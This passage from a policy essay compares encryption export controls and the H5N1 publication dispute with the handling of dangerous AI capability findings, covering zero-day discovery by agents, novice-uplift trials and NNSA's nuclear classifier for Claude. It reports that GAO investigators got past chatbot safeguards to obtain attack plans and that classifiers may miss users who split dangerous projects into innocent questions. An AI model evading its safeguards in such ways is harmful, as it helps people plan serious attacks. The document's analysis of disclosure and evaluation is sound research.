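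The Clinton administration also tried to let people have strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls with a classified method and came with a copy of its key that investigators could obtain. Nearly all the written comments opposed the plan, according to the National Research Council. The government still adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994, but few private buyers wanted the chip.

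In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. Foreign customers who could not buy a strong American product could buy one elsewhere, so the controls now cost American software firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone determined to get it. The firms made this argument in Washington.

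In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most of the licensing at the end of 1996, relaxed the rules. Firms could export mass-market products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the new rules also allowed the department to exempt publicly available encryption source code from licensing.

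Some historians hold that the controls still delayed mass-market encryption by years. American firms found it expensive to maintain separate domestic and export versions, so many Americans ended up with weakly encrypted software even though the law let them use encryption of any strength. Keeping strong methods out of national standards had a similar effect, because vendors were reluctant to use nonstandard ones. Corrigan-Gibbs considers the NSA's influence over standards particularly effective.

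An intelligence agency that reads foreign messages every day benefits from each year that the spread of encryption is delayed. But it is hard to know how much of the delay the controls caused. Inman recalled that foreigners adopted encryption more slowly than he had feared mainly because they did not want it: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Hellman added that people who did use strong tools often made mistakes that an agency could exploit. This evidence does not justify crediting the controls with the whole delay, but they probably did delay encryption in the products people used.

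### The bill for weak ciphers

Browsers and web servers kept the old export ciphers for compatibility long after the government stopped requiring them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher. An attacker between them could alter the browser's request so that the server offered a 512-bit RSA key, the size the export rules had once allowed for this step. Several browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker could then break the key by factoring a number, which is much easier than guessing a key of that length. By 2015 this took several hours and about $100 of rented computing, and it let the attacker read and change the traffic.

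Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method. This time the flaw was in the protocol, so browsers without the bug were vulnerable too. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number. The team spent a week on calculations for that prime and then needed about a minute to break any connection that used it. They estimated that this exposed about 7 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular.

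American users and companies were among those at risk, 15 years after the rule that had produced the weak ciphers. Officials in the 1990s had weighed lost intelligence against lost sales, but building a weakness into shared software also created a security risk that changing the regulations could not remove.

### Three lawsuits over source code

In February 1994, Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said the book was in the public domain and did not need one. Karn then asked about a floppy disk of source code from the book. After he appealed, the State Department (1995) confirmed that the disk was a "defense article" on the Munitions List.

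Karn sued. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claims under the export statute and ruled for the government on the constitutional ones. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code, but he thought the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. While Karn's appeal was pending, the government moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department. In *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court, and no appeals court ever decided whether Richey was right.

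Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the export rules was more successful for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short scrambled output. He thought the distinction was absurd and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how to build an encryption system around a hash function. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, his academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that he could publish the paper.

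In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges ruled for Bernstein. They compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. They reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into "object code", the ones and zeros that control the machine. The government argued that source code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could make a computer do something. The majority refused to let "one drop of 'direct functionality'" cancel the protection the code would otherwise have.

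The judges then applied the rule against prior restraint. They objected to three features of the licensing system:

- officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard;
- the 90-day limit on decisions disappeared if they referred an application to the President;
- an applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the decision.

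A licensing law with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a judge might therefore have survived. The government never argued that publishing Snuffle would cause the direct and immediate damage that Justice Stewart had required in the Pentagon Papers case, so the court did not have to weigh a claim like the one in the hydrogen-bomb case. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not decide whether object code is speech, and it said that much software surely isn't expressive.

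Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that Bernstein used source code to express ideas, but pointed out that most people want encryption code for what it does and never read it. He thought exporting it was more like shipping a tool than making a speech. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back. In 2003 the trial judge, who had ruled for Bernstein three times, held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. Some later accounts say the case ended in a settlement, but the Clearinghouse's record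 does not show one.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The trial judge ruled that encryption source code was too functional for constitutional protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the export rules had just changed, so the court told the trial judge to consider whether Junger could still challenge them. It did not hold that the old rules were unconstitutional. *Junger* is still binding precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, unlike *Bernstein*, which people quote far more often but which is not binding anywhere.

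### Are model weights speech?

In 2024, when the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems, a group of civil-liberties organisations and academics warned that courts might find such controls on published weights unconstitutional. They relied on the encryption cases.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Snuffle does not extend to model weights. A programmer can learn how Snuffle works by reading it, but no one, however skilled, can learn much from reading a list of several billion numbers. Because weights tell a computer what to do, he compares them to object code, which the Ninth Circuit left out of its ruling. He also borrows an argument from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to teach someone how a padlock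 works is to hand them one. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, including robbing a bank to show how it is done.

People can publish scientific data even if the raw numbers mean little to a reader. Rozenshtein argues that weights are different because people mostly use them to run a model, and seldom as a description of anything. He allows for exceptions. If someone posted weights to protest regulation, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message. A ban might also violate users' rights by stopping them from using a model at all, though most users reach models through a company's servers and never handle the weights.

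EFF, which represented Bernstein, takes the opposite view. After the government used export controls in 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models, EFF argued that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. It accepts that AI raises new questions and that serious cyber risks may justify some regulation. Its stronger, procedural argument is that officials imposed the controls on their own authority, without clear and fair standards. The Ninth Circuit objected to much the same thing in 1999.

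Rozenshtein's argument that model weights are not speech is the stronger one for most uses. It is weaker for researchers who publish weights so that colleagues can study how a model represents ideas. Studying weights requires a computer, but these researchers are exchanging scientific work, and the Ninth Circuit relied heavily on evidence of how cryptographers used code. Even if a court decided that weights are speech, it could still uphold limits on distributing them. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

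A written capability finding has a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection than code does. Lindgate's statement that its model wrote working attacks on 31 of 50 programs is an ordinary English sentence that no computer can run, so the government could not say it was regulating only a function and not ideas. The Ninth Circuit thought Bernstein's English instructions were even closer to the centre of the First Amendment than his code, although they explained how to do something, which Lindgate's score does not. Even Judge Nelson relied on the fact that the export rules did not restrict printed articles.

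### Findings, test material and weights compared with ciphers

A finding, like a cipher, is short and easy to copy. RSA can be described in a paragraph and Lindgate's score in a line. Once either is public, an export licence cannot make it secret again. The finding may also be easier to rediscover, because it took gifted mathematicians to repeat what Cocks had done, while an ordinary customer could repeat Lindgate's test.

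The comparison fails if Lindgate has not released the model. Anyone who knows the idea behind RSA can use it, but nobody outside the company can test a model that it keeps on its own machines. A finding about an unreleased model could stay secret as long as the staff keep quiet and no rival builds something similar. An official therefore has much more reason to ask for silence before a release than after it. Findings also become less important as people stop using a model, whereas RSA is still in use almost 50 years later.

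Test material is closer to Bernstein's source code. Security engineers read attack code to understand a flaw, and attackers run it. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit would probably treat such material as speech, and one that followed the DVD ruling might still let the government restrict it. But one of the main arguments for publishing ciphers does not apply to test material. Cryptographers publish a method so that others can try to break it, and they trust it more when those attempts fail. Publishing the answers to an AI test spoils the test, so companies and test designers have reasons to keep test material closed whatever secrecy law requires.

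The history of DES offers some support for keeping attack methods secret. Some changes the NSA suggested to IBM made the cipher stronger against differential cryptanalysis, a way of recovering keys by comparing how a cipher treats similar messages. IBM's designers knew of the technique by 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Outside researchers did not publish it until about 1990. The secrecy did relatively little harm to the public because the designers had already protected the cipher that most businesses used. An AI company that finds an attack could likewise fix the software first and publish later.

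In the 1990s, PGP ran on the buyer's home computer, and no company could switch it off. The owner of a closed model can cut off a customer in an afternoon, and training a comparable model takes far more money and computing than writing an encryption program. Export controls on closed weights could therefore work much better than those on ciphers did, at least until foreign developers offer models that are nearly as good, which had happened with encryption products by 1999.

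Open weights are bulkier than PGP, but people can copy and share them in much the same way, and a developer cannot recall the copies. A government that wants to control them has to act before the developer publishes, which would require a licensing system. If a court decided that publishing weights was speech, officials would face the questions that the Commerce Department could not answer in *Bernstein*: what standard they apply, how long they may take, and which judge can overrule them.

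## Dangerous findings from universities and small firms

In 2011 two research groups with US government grants made forms of a deadly bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Officials wanted to keep part of the results out of scientific journals but had almost no legal way to do so. Universities and small companies that study AI models now work under much the same rules.

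### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that spreads easily among birds. It rarely infects people, but it often kills those it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry. Scientists did not know whether it could evolve to pass easily from person to person.

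The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid for two groups to investigate. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The groups worked independently with different methods, and both made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature* in Britain.

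That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts. Its members voted unanimously against publishing them in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They wanted the journals to print the general conclusions, so that health agencies would know about the threat, but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would find a way to pass those details to people with a legitimate need for them.

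The Department of Health and Human Services sent these requests to the authors and editors in December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described them as "non-binding". The department has no authority over what publishers print, and it had already failed once to talk a journal out of publishing a paper. Congress had passed no law for virus research like the Atomic Energy Act, which the government had used against *The Progressive*. The journals agreed to wait anyway, and many leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused this kind of experiment until January 2013.

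### The board changes its mind

In February 2012 the WHO gathered a small group of flu and public-health experts, who recommended publishing both papers in full. The authors showed them unpublished data and clarified several points about what the viruses could do. The experts also saw practical problems with redaction. Nobody had a system for giving the missing details to selected readers. Under an international agreement, countries that supply virus samples are also supposed to share in the benefits of the research, so some might stop sending samples if the United States held back the results.

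The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some further scientific clarification. The majority thought nobody could use the revised papers to cause harm in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also thought the details might help people monitor wild viruses for dangerous changes.

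The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's manuscript was "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse it. They doubted that the monitoring of wild viruses was good enough to benefit much from the details. One of them later wrote to NIH that the review process had been flawed. Both papers appeared in 2012.

If the majority was right in March, the board had unanimously overestimated the danger the previous autumn and needed a wider discussion with the authors to correct the mistake. A committee that classified the manuscripts at the outset might never have had that discussion. But the second meeting also included a classified briefing, so openness was not the only thing that changed members' minds, and a third of the board still thought publication was a serious error.

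Several conditions for workable secrecy were missing. Two laboratories had reached the same result at about the same time, and the director of one, which was in another country, had already told a conference about it. Health officials in places where the virus was circulating could use the findings. The methods were a much better candidate for secrecy than the conclusion, because they would stay sensitive for years and few laboratories could have worked them out. The board had tried to separate the methods from the conclusion.

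### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government did have a legal tool in the European Union's export rules, although they were not designed for scientific papers. The rules require a licence to export certain goods and knowledge that could contribute to weapons. On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the EU, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012).

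The rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier said his work qualified, but the government disagreed. He had weakened his case by also describing the work as a practical aid to monitoring and vaccine development. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. If he had published without a licence, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He did apply, under protest, and the government granted the licence in April, according to a timeline hosted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office.

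Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court said that exceptions to the export rules should be read strictly and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, but only because Erasmus had received its licence and so had no grounds to sue. No court has settled whether the government was entitled to require a licence. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the export-control system remained in place.

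Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, discussed the result in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He said that a scientist who objects to the requirement should go to court before applying for a licence. He also pointed out that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally have needed no licence, even though people around the world could have read it within minutes.

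US export rules would probably have produced the opposite result, because submitting the paper to a journal, the act that got Fouchier into trouble in the Netherlands, would have exempted it from those rules. The US government had paid for the research but, unlike its Dutch ally, could only make requests about the manuscript.

### Classified or unrestricted

The US government's weak position was partly its own choice. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. A study chaired by Dale Corson found that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of technology, but little of it through open scientific communication. On 21 September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (White House, 1985).

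The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Under its policy, the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify them where national security requires control. Each agency has to decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract, according to a White House statement published the following week. An agency that chooses not to classify a project therefore should not later ask the researchers to treat their results as "sensitive".

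The directive is a presidential policy, so a president can replace it, and it does not override statutes such as the export laws. Even so, it has lasted well. The Federation of American Scientists reported on a later Defense Department memo, almost identical to one from 2008, that promised not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless the work was classified.

In 2011 the biosecurity board wanted a compromise between the directive's two options, an unclassified paper with some pages that only approved readers could see. The government promised in December to set up a system for this. A little over three months later the board was still calling for one and acknowledged that many of the obstacles were legal. Export law also complicates such compromises. The Congressional Research Service noted that researchers can lose the exclusion for fundamental research if they let someone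 review their results for sensitive information before publication.

The larger difficulty is that the directive relies on an agency recognising dangerous research before it begins, yet Fouchier was reportedly surprised that his experiment had worked. Suppose a professor wins a federal grant to test whether AI models can write secure software, and nobody at the agency sees a reason to classify the project. She uses part of the grant to repeat the test that Lindgate, the invented Seattle company, ran on its own model. If her students get working attacks on 40 of the 50 programs, compared with Lindgate's 31, their result is unrestricted under the directive. The agency can ask them to be careful with the attack code, as the biosecurity board asked Fouchier and Kawaoka to be careful with their methods.

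### A drug company's toxic molecules

An AI finding of this sort came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a very small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses machine learning to look for new drugs. In 2020 a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at the conference it runs every two years on chemical and biological weapons. The organisers wanted to hear how someone might misuse drug-discovery software, which the company's scientists had never thought about.

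Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a colleague, Fabio Urbina, decided to try. Their software normally avoids toxic molecules, but they had it look for them. In less than six hours on an ordinary computer, it proposed about 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included known chemical weapons and many new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

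The result made both men uncomfortable, and they stopped without narrowing down the list, making any of the molecules or checking whether anyone could. They presented the work in Switzerland and, in 2022, published a short commentary on it with two colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The commentary left out details of their method, although the journal's reviewers could see them. They also briefed the White House science office.

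The authors published their conclusion and withheld the method, much as the biosecurity board had wanted in 2011. This worked better than it had then, perhaps because no health agency needed the method for its own work, but it was entirely voluntary. The government had helped pay for the company's software, and by 2024 the firm had received more than 20 grants worth about $21.2 million, according to *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024), a talk at a US government seminar. The grants for finding medicines did not include a plan for what to do if the software turned out to be good at finding poisons.

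The result is easy to overstate. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told *Scientific American* that things that look possible in theory have repeatedly proved impossible in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, similarly says that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that the molecules were toxic, since nobody tested them. Critics could make these points only because the researchers had published their work.

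Withholding the method probably gave limited protection. Ekins and his colleagues noted that similar software was freely available and that hundreds of other companies were using AI to look for drugs. Any of those companies could have tried the same thing.

### Can a chatbot help a beginner in the laboratory?

The software in the 2022 report was a specialised tool for chemists. More recent studies examine what general-purpose AI models can do for people with little training, and outside researchers have produced some of the best evidence.

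*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks related to producing a virus. The virus does not cause disease, and laboratories use it to carry genes. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

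Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not rule out a fairly large effect. The AI group's true success rate could plausibly have been from about a quarter of the other group's to more than two and a half times as high.

Other measures were somewhat more favourable to AI. The researchers broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI group reached the step. A statistical model that pooled the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people using AI became less impressed by it, while those without it became more convinced that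 it would have helped.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports a very different result for work done on a computer. Novices answered difficult biology questions from eight sets of tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

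The two findings are compatible, because answering a question about an experiment is a different task from keeping cells alive for several weeks. Participants in the laboratory trial also had trouble getting accurate answers to the hardest design questions. But an official who saw only the computer study might want to classify it, while one who saw only the trial might see nothing worth hiding. If governments suppressed only the alarming results, everyone else would underestimate what the models can do.

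Both studies also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the models the participants had used were no longer the best available. Researchers have to repeat this work regularly, and more groups can do that if they can read each other's methods.

### Tests that find real software flaws

Cybersecurity researchers face a more immediate problem because their tests can uncover flaws in software that people are using. A flaw still unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day.

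*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested whether AI models could find flaws in commercial programs without seeing the source code. The researchers built an AI agent, a system in which a model uses software tools to work through a task by itself. It found 39 zero-days in Microsoft Windows. The researchers reported all 39 to Microsoft, which awarded $203,000 in bounties for the reports.

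The results also depended heavily on elicitation. Ordinary commercial agents were nearly as good as the researchers' own system at spotting possible flaws, but they struggled to prove the flaws were real. With the team's special tools, they became competitive at that too. The researchers' full system took about 28,600 lines of code. Another group with the same models could repeat the work, but it would need time and expertise unless the researchers shared their tools.

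*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) found zero-days almost by accident. Its researchers were testing how well agents, including ones using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could reproduce flaws that browser makers had already fixed. Some of the agents' attacks also worked on the latest versions of the software. The tests revealed two new flaws in the part of Google's Chrome that runs web programs, and one in Firefox's equivalent that someone else had already reported. Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one of the Chrome flaws.

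In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), researchers deliberately tested AI agents on unpublished software flaws, after reporting them privately to the people responsible for the software but before a fix was available. They also used 209 public flaws. One purpose was to see whether an attack could still succeed after a defender had apparently repaired the software. Unpublished flaws are useful for this because a model can't have read about them during training, but being unpublished also made them dangerous until somebody fixed the software.

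Researchers handled the unpublished flaws in these studies through the custom of coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker first, keep the flaw secret for a short time so that the maker can repair the software, and then publish. No general US rule requires researchers to show results like these to the government, although a grant or contract may do so. If a government classified the flaws, it would have to make an immediate exception for Microsoft and Google or leave their customers exposed.

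The custom is harder to apply to biology. If a model turns out to be good at helping people make a dangerous virus, its developer can add filters, but nobody can send out a patch that makes people immune. Many organizations would have to respond, including health agencies, laboratories and companies that sell biological materials.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a government office that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and outside researchers, and pass the important ones to the agencies best placed to act before the news became public. They also wanted AI companies to set up clear procedures for reports from independent researchers. They found that people who discover a dangerous capability have several reasons not to tell the government. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing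 definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague, so a researcher might not know whether a result was worth reporting.

### Who can restrain an outside researcher?

Funders can limit what outside researchers do by attaching conditions to their money. In March 2012, during the bird-flu dispute, the US government issued a policy under which agencies would look for dangerous biology research in the projects they funded and try to reduce the risks early. This deals with the timing problem better than a last-minute review of a manuscript does. But the policy covered only federally funded life-science research. A team with a private donor, or with only a chatbot subscription, has no federal funder to set such conditions.

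Journals can refuse a paper, and since 2003 many editors have screened submissions for their weapons potential. But editors make their own decisions, and after the bird-flu affair the editors of *Nature* said that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting them to selected readers. AI researchers commonly post their papers online before any journal has seen them, so editors have little to hold back.

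University ethics boards are of limited help with dangerous findings. They review studies with human participants and would look closely at the safety of beginners in a laboratory, but under US federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A study that tests a model's ability to attack software may have no human participants, and so may never come before such a board.

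The remaining control is the developer's terms of service, under which a company can close the account of someone who uses its model to work on weapons or break into computers. This sanction is stronger than any the biosecurity board had, because the company can apply it immediately and in almost any country. But it may also deter a careful researcher who wants to warn the public, and closing an account does not take back a result. It also has no effect on people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

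Information can get past all of these controls, which were never meant to keep a secret from a determined person. They work mainly because most researchers don't want to help anyone cause harm. The bird-flu researchers paused their experiments, Ekins and his colleagues withheld their method, and the cybersecurity teams told the software makers first. A law that treated such people as likely leakers might make them less willing to cooperate.

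### Access to the strongest versions

Outside researchers often can't find out everything a model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to different words. White-box access includes the model's full internal workings and the ability to train it further.

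Even black-box access varies widely. Some evaluators get a version without the usual refusals and filters. Ordinary customers get the commercial product, where safeguards may hide a dangerous ability and usage limits may stop them from repeating a test often enough to get a reliable result. Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, and UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

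The case for keeping the most serious findings secret is stronger when only a few evaluators can test an unreleased model without its safeguards, because a government or a company knows who they are and can ask them to keep quiet. Charnock and colleagues recommend nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts and records of what each evaluator did, to stop evaluators from leaking a company's secrets. These measures come close to meeting the second condition of workable secrecy, that few people hold the information and have a duty to keep it secret. The duty would come from a contract with the company, so the state would not need to classify anything.

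The safeguards on public versions have a limited effect. In Zhang's study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive biology information they needed despite the safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has white-box access to it without signing a nondisclosure agreement.

Limited access also makes mistakes more likely. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with too little access may miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they could not repeat their tests. Other researchers can catch such errors if they can test the same version of the model and read how the first team tested it. An evaluator who signs a strict agreement may learn more about the model but may not be able to share enough for others to check the result.

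## Nuclear-weapons testing of Claude with the US government

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's AI model Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It later helped Anthropic develop a program that looks for users seeking such help from Claude. Classification suited this work well because the most sensitive knowledge involved had belonged to the government for decades.

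### Answers the company could not mark

Suppose an Anthropic engineer without a security clearance asks Claude how part of a warhead works, and Claude gives a confident answer. She can't tell whether it is right. A correct answer may be Restricted Data, which is secret by law no matter who produced it. She could ask an official, but a "yes" would confirm a secret to someone who isn't allowed to know it. Even "no comment" could reveal something if the official had answered her other questions. The government's own court statements revealed information this way in the hydrogen-bomb case.

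The engineer would also struggle to write a list of questions that Claude should refuse. She could find the obvious ones in public sources, but she wouldn't know which small details had taken weapons laboratories years to work out.

The solution was to have people who already knew the answers test the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Cleared staff can ask secret questions there and mark the answers without revealing the questions or answers to the company. Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found.

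### What the government handed over

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators". According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the indicators were meant to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team.

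Someone can use an indicator to know what to watch for without learning why it matters. A museum can ask its guards to report any visitor who asks about the wiring behind a certain display case without explaining how the alarm works. But the guards still learn that the wiring is important, so the museum wouldn't want to post the instruction at the entrance. The NNSA's list is probably sensitive in the same way, since it shows which topics worry weapons experts.

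Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. To test it, the company needed correctly labelled conversations. The NNSA could not share its classified material, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its customers' conversations. The company therefore generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

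| Material | Who produced it | Who received it | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in the secure environment | NNSA | Cleared staff | That they took place |
| Risk indicators and example prompts | NNSA | Anthropic | A general description |
| Artificial test prompts | Anthropic | NNSA saw the results | How it made them |
| Classifier | Anthropic, with NNSA advice | Anthropic runs it | Its accuracy |

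### How good is the classifier?

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly, catching 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagging no harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that it had passed the other 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as benign.

All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that the classifier missed must equal 3.8 per cent of all prompts. About 73 per cent of the prompts were therefore harmful. In a set of 300, that would mean about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

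Eighty harmless prompts are a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless prompts would have about a 9 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80. False alarms matter more in real use, where nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is a student, a journalist or somebody following the news. Suppose 100,000 people discuss nuclear subjects with Claude and ten of them want help with a bomb. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless conversations, reviewers would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find nine or ten real cases.

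Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real conversations but gave no detection or false-alarm rates for them.

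The laboratory score is also limited because the classifier came from the NNSA's list and the test prompts came from its examples. A high score therefore mainly shows that Anthropic followed the government's guidance correctly. It is little evidence that the list is complete, or that the classifier would catch a careful user who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. The NNSA may have checked both, but outsiders have no way to do so.

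*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) also gives reason for caution about chatbot safeguards in general. It reports that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not stop investigators at the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, from developing detailed plans for attacks. The office did not test the nuclear classifier, and someone who got past the classifier would still need fissile material.

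### Why secrecy worked here

The case meets most of the six conditions for workable secrecy. As in 1979, the government controlled the knowledge by law, the secrets would last for decades, and the public had little need of them. This time the secrets also stayed among a fairly small group of people obliged to keep them, because the government's own cleared staff did the secret part of the testing. The NNSA could spend a year on the tests without the secrets becoming outdated.

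The condition that rediscovery should be difficult is less straightforward. A model trained on public sources might work out as much about the hydrogen bomb as Morland and Hansen did. But the finding about Claude was hard to rediscover, because any customer could ask Claude nuclear questions but couldn't tell how well it had done without the secret answers. Lindgate's test is different because the tester can see that an attack works when it gets into the program.

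A US secrecy order doesn't bind Russian or Chinese weapons scientists, who could check the accuracy of Claude's answers themselves. This undermines the order less than it would in most fields, because their governments also want to keep weapon designs secret.

### Keeping the test secret and publishing the result

If the NNSA had asked Claude 100 secret questions and published only that Claude got 12 right, readers would have learned nothing about how to build a weapon. If it had also published the questions, readers would have learned which problems weapon designers consider important. Publishing the marked answers as well would have revealed the secrets themselves.

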